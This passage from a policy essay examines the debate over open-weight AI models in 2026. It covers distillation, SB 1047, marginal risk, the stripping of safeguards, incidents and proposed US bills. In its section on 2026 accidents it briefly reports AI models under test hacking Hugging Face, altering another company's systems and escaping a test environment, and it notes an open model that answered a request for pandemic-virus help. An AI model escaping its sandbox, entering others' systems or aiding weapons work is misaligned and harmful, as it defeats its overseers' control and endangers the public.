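Distillation makes the independence of open models harder to judge. A developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one such project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train a version of Qwen. The developers pay for each answer once and can reuse it as often as they like.

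A US official told Reuters that distillation on an industrial scale was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Both sides have an interest in their answer. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how much of the progress it explains. Reuters adds that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. Amodei thinks it can bring China within a few months of the US frontier, but not past it.

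If the official is right, open models could fall behind once American companies learn to block distillation. A company might try to do this by giving worse answers to suspected competitors, as Anthropic did under a short-lived policy. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. But the dependence is mutual, because Western labs also use Chinese models as teachers, according to Sequoia Capital. A student model that has been trained and released also keeps working without access to its teacher.

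### Whether many uncontrolled systems would be worse

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Pick Your Poison* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that spreading power widely through open weights, as Tunney hopes to do, could go badly even if every model did what its owner asked. Once AI systems make better decisions than people, a business that lets its AI run things will beat one that insists on human judgment. Its competitors must copy it or fail, and people end up handing over more and more of civilization without anyone having chosen that outcome. If only a few groups controlled the most powerful systems, they could keep some areas of life for human decisions without worrying about a more ruthless competitor, but they would also be deciding for everyone else. Mowshowitz says all of the options "sound terrifying."

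Howard responds to the dangers of openness by arguing that most people aren't bad, and that we are safer with many well-equipped defenders than with a few. This is a reasonable reply to worries about criminals, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz, whose scenario requires only ordinary people trying to keep up. Konwinski argues that wide participation helps researchers find and correct mistakes. That would help them understand the problem, but a business that understood it would still face the same pressure from its competitors.

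A model that summarizes letters on a laptop won't push people out of running the economy, so Mowshowitz's argument is a poor objection to llamafile as people use it today. But his argument and the argument against concentrated power both get stronger as models improve, so it is difficult to take one seriously and dismiss the other. Alexander, who takes both seriously, is neutral on open weights. He doubts that they will last but thinks their supporters deserve a chance to try, because the other ways for ordinary people to stay independent are "fewer and harder".

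## Whether safety rules should restrict the release of weights

Tunney takes no public position on safety restrictions, but Mozilla, her partner on llamafile, does. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would make AI less safe and help a few large companies tighten their hold on it.

### The fight over SB 1047

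The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance and report safety incidents, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). Earlier drafts would also have created a state office to oversee models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final version that September, objecting that it was not based on an analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

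SB 1047 would not have required developers to get a license before releasing a model, but its opponents thought it would still hurt open-weight models. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, conceded that the bill banned no existing open model but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. The word "gradual" makes sense if training costs keep rising, because more models would then cross a fixed threshold each year. By now the bill might have covered the largest open-weight models, though almost certainly not one as small as Qwen 3.8 27B.

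In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Jeremy Howard traced the bill's trouble to its repeated use of "deploy" and "release" without defining either. Releasing a model means making its weights available, while deploying it means using it in a product or service. Howard wants the law to govern deployment, because weights do nothing until somebody runs them. He had already praised the EU's plan to regulate "high-risk applications" of AI.

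Suppose the legal-aid office let Qwen decide which clients get a lawyer, and the model turned away people whose letters were badly written. Alibaba released the model, but the office made the harmful decision to use it this way. Alibaba could hardly have foreseen that use, or thousands of others. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* similarly objected that the original developer would have had to report safety incidents involving any derivative of its model. For open weights, that could include versions the developer had never heard of.

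Chamber of Progress, an industry group, also argued that compliance costs would favor the largest companies. This is a good argument against rules that apply to everyone, since an annual audit is a much heavier burden for a company with ten employees than for one with ten thousand. It is weaker against SB 1047, because a company that can spend $100 million training one model can afford an auditor. Gandhi (2024), in *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point*, made roughly this reply for Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, and stressed that the bill applied only to the most powerful models.

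### After the weights are out

Howard's rule works when regulators can find whoever deployed the model and that person cares about the law. Regulators could fine the legal-aid office, but they would have much more trouble with someone preparing a cyberattack at home.

The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, suspend the account and repair whichever safeguard failed. Nobody can do any of this when a model runs locally, and the privacy that protects the office's clients also protects the attacker. Even Microsoft and the other companies that signed its letter defending open weights conceded that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

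Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models. Filters and monitoring on a company's servers do not come with the download, and users can undo the safety training with further training. Transformer reported that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but it became much easier in the months before May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

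MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model for help making a virus that could start a pandemic, and it answered. An answer isn't necessarily correct or useful, so the test is better evidence of missing safeguards than of a dangerous ability.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, doesn't think removable safeguards are a reason to give up on rules. He notes that customers can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can stop offering fine-tuning to a customer who abuses it. He is more persuasive on enforcement. The reporter Tony Peng argued that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers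 that people have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and US law can reach both.

The size of the model largely determines which of them is right. MiniMax-M4 is far too big for home computers, so most people who wanted to misuse it would have to rent servers. Qwen 3.8 27B fits on a memory stick. A ban could therefore make the largest models much harder to use, but it would do little to keep people from using a good small one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly concludes that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

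### Marginal risk

A model may be able to help a criminal without making the world more dangerous, if the criminal could already get the same help elsewhere. People who study releases therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Another model that can write scam emails adds almost no risk, because plenty of models can do that already. The first open-weight model that can break into well-defended systems by itself could add a lot, even if a closed model had the same ability, because the closed model's maker can refuse to help. A second such open-weight model a week later would add little. Developers therefore have to reassess the added risk for each release.

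They also have to choose what to compare each model with. If each of ten releases makes attackers 10% more effective than the one before, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but together the releases make attackers about 2.6 times as effective (1.1 to the tenth power). Comparing each model only with the latest open model would miss this cumulative increase.

The baseline of what people can already download is rising quickly. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, by mid-2027 people will be able to download models with the cyber capabilities that only closed models have in December 2026. In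 summer 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz expected open models to match Anthropic's Mythos within a year (*AI #179 Part 2*, 2026).

Criminals may also be able to get capable AI without open weights. Microsoft's letter notes that closed models can be breached or misused, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that restrictions would keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers. Stolen or resold access to closed models lowers the marginal risk of an open release, because some attackers would have had help anyway. Some risk remains, because a closed model's maker can cut off accounts it catches misusing the model, and a free download also serves people who lack the skill or money to get access another way.

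The accidents of 2026 mostly involved closed models. An OpenAI model under test hacked Hugging Face that summer, and Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems after a testing firm left it connected to the internet. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also escaped its test environment, but MacCarthy notes that it did not break into anyone else's systems. The programmer antirez concludes that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks, because the first serious incident will probably happen inside a leading lab. He may well be right about accidents, but a lab can shut down its own model after one, and nobody can shut down a published model that criminals are misusing.

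### Whether wide access helps defenders

Microsoft's co-signers argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. They add that many teams looking at an open model will find more of its weaknesses. Mowshowitz replies that this second idea comes from open-source software, where anyone can read the code and repair it, and mostly doesn't apply to weights. Researchers can test open weights for bad behavior, but they can't fix the copies other people have already downloaded.

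The point about equally capable defenders is stronger, at least for software. A company that uses an open model to find a flaw in its software can often fix it within days. Dario Amodei doubts this is true of biology. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponize a virus using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense would take years even in the best case.

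A rare disaster of this kind can outweigh many ordinary benefits. A release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling an attack that killed a million people would cause an expected 1,000 deaths. Yet 999 times out of 1,000, the release would look harmless. A good safety record so far is therefore weak evidence about this kind of risk.

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander still favors waiting to seek a ban on open weights. He thinks fighting for one now would use up all the political influence of people worried about AI, and fail. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it 1,000 times more effective, and that a small attack at the earlier stage would frighten the government into a ban. He notes that the median number of deaths in the bioterrorist incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects hacking to cause alarm even sooner, perhaps costing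 billions of dollars but not destroying civilization.

He also gives the best objection to his own plan. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that AI might pass from the first stage to the second before anyone attempts an attack. Going from twice to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings. That would leave four and a half years for a warning if effectiveness doubled every six months, or nine months if it doubled every month. Nobody knows the real rate. A ban after the warning also would not remove the copies people already had.

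### The summer of 2026

The debate over open weights became urgent in Washington in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), US officials accused the company of copying abilities from American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said such conduct could lead to sanctions. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics pointed out that companies selling closed models stand to gain from such warnings.

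Microsoft's letter came out two days later. By August 2, 235 companies had signed it, including Mozilla and OpenAI, which signed a little late, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. The signers asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared data and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is their main disagreement with people who fear a sudden catastrophe, who think it would be too late to act once the harm had been demonstrated.

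Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei wrote on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would be pointless, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called for mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Models from universities and startups would mostly be exempt because they are less capable. He thinks the tests would have to be global, and that China might agree to them because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

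Amodei's proposal answers the complaint about compliance costs fairly well but leaves open what happens to a model that fails testing. Alexander notes that Anthropic praised open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Mandatory testing has little point unless a failed test blocks publication, but if it does, the requirement could soon amount to a ban on the best open models. Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favor large AI companies. It adds that professionals have legitimate reasons to use open models on sensitive data, as the legal-aid office does.

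### Releasing weights later or to fewer people

Developers have options between publishing the weights and keeping them secret. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness, chosen according to demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting. The Next Web reported that under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, vetted organizations get early use of its cyber models to find and fix security flaws but never receive the weights. Mowshowitz cites Neil Chowdhury's suggestion that researchers could study a model's internals without the developer putting its weights online. That would partly address the R Street coalition's worry that SB 1047 would hold back research into how models work. The weights could still leak, as happened when Meta gave out download links for its first LLaMA model.

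A developer could also give defenders access first and publish the weights several months later. This could help a lot with software, because companies could repair flaws before attackers had the same model. It would help much less with biology if defenses take years. The delay works only if no rival publishes a comparable model in the meantime, which is hard to arrange while companies in several countries compete.

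For users of llamafile, a delayed release is much easier to accept than vetted access. After waiting six months, they still get a copy that nobody can take away. Vetting would make them depend on the developer's approval for as long as they use the model, and Tunney built llamafile to avoid that dependence.

### US review and the bills in Congress

The Trump administration runs a voluntary safety review for advanced models, and little about it is public. MacCarthy says it apparently excludes open-weight models and argues that it should cover them. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the closed model that got into another company's systems. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the closed version carefully and releasing the open one without that review. His argument is difficult to dispute, since a mistake in the open version would be harder to correct.

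California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Several federal proposals are competing in Congress. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the Great American AI Act, which would license the auditors who inspect developers but not the models themselves. Mowshowitz discusses the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, though he hadn't yet read the first in full. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its terms. The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on November 19 in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan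 AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

| Proposal | Stage | Threshold | Main powers and duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Safety reports before deployment; audits by licensed outside organizations |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, summer 2026 | Very large revenue and AI spending, for the strictest rules | Safety frameworks; incident reports; emergency shutdown |
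| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced, summer 2026 | Large revenue | Ability to shut a model down on request; fines of around $20 million a day |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked, October 2026 | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Government power to block release or use |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November 2026 | Serious and immediate danger, for the emergency power | Safety frameworks; incident reports; civil penalties; power to stop a model |

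Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Congress had passed none of these by early December 2026. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Most of these proposals would let a developer go ahead unless officials used their power to block it, whereas a licensing regime would make the developer wait for approval. Mowshowitz does describe part of the FRONTIER Act as a "full licensing scheme", but says it applies only above very large thresholds.

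Emergency powers don't suit open weights very well. Officials can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but by the time a published model poses an imminent danger, other people have copies. Anthropic's draft would therefore help against dangerous open weights mainly if officials recognized the danger before release. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

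The AI Kill Switch Act avoids the problem by covering only models that companies host. Mowshowitz says supporters of open weights fear that the definition could later change and leave them with a duty they can't fulfill. He has little sympathy for this sort of worry, because he thinks a law can't both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophes, so people have to choose. A tested threshold would be a compromise between the two, but he is right that a rule that never stops an open release can't prevent harm from one.

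Courts may limit how far a rule can restrict the release of weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends that any law licensing them include free-speech protections. Other proposals would encourage open models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A month later, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a legal safe harbor for open weights.
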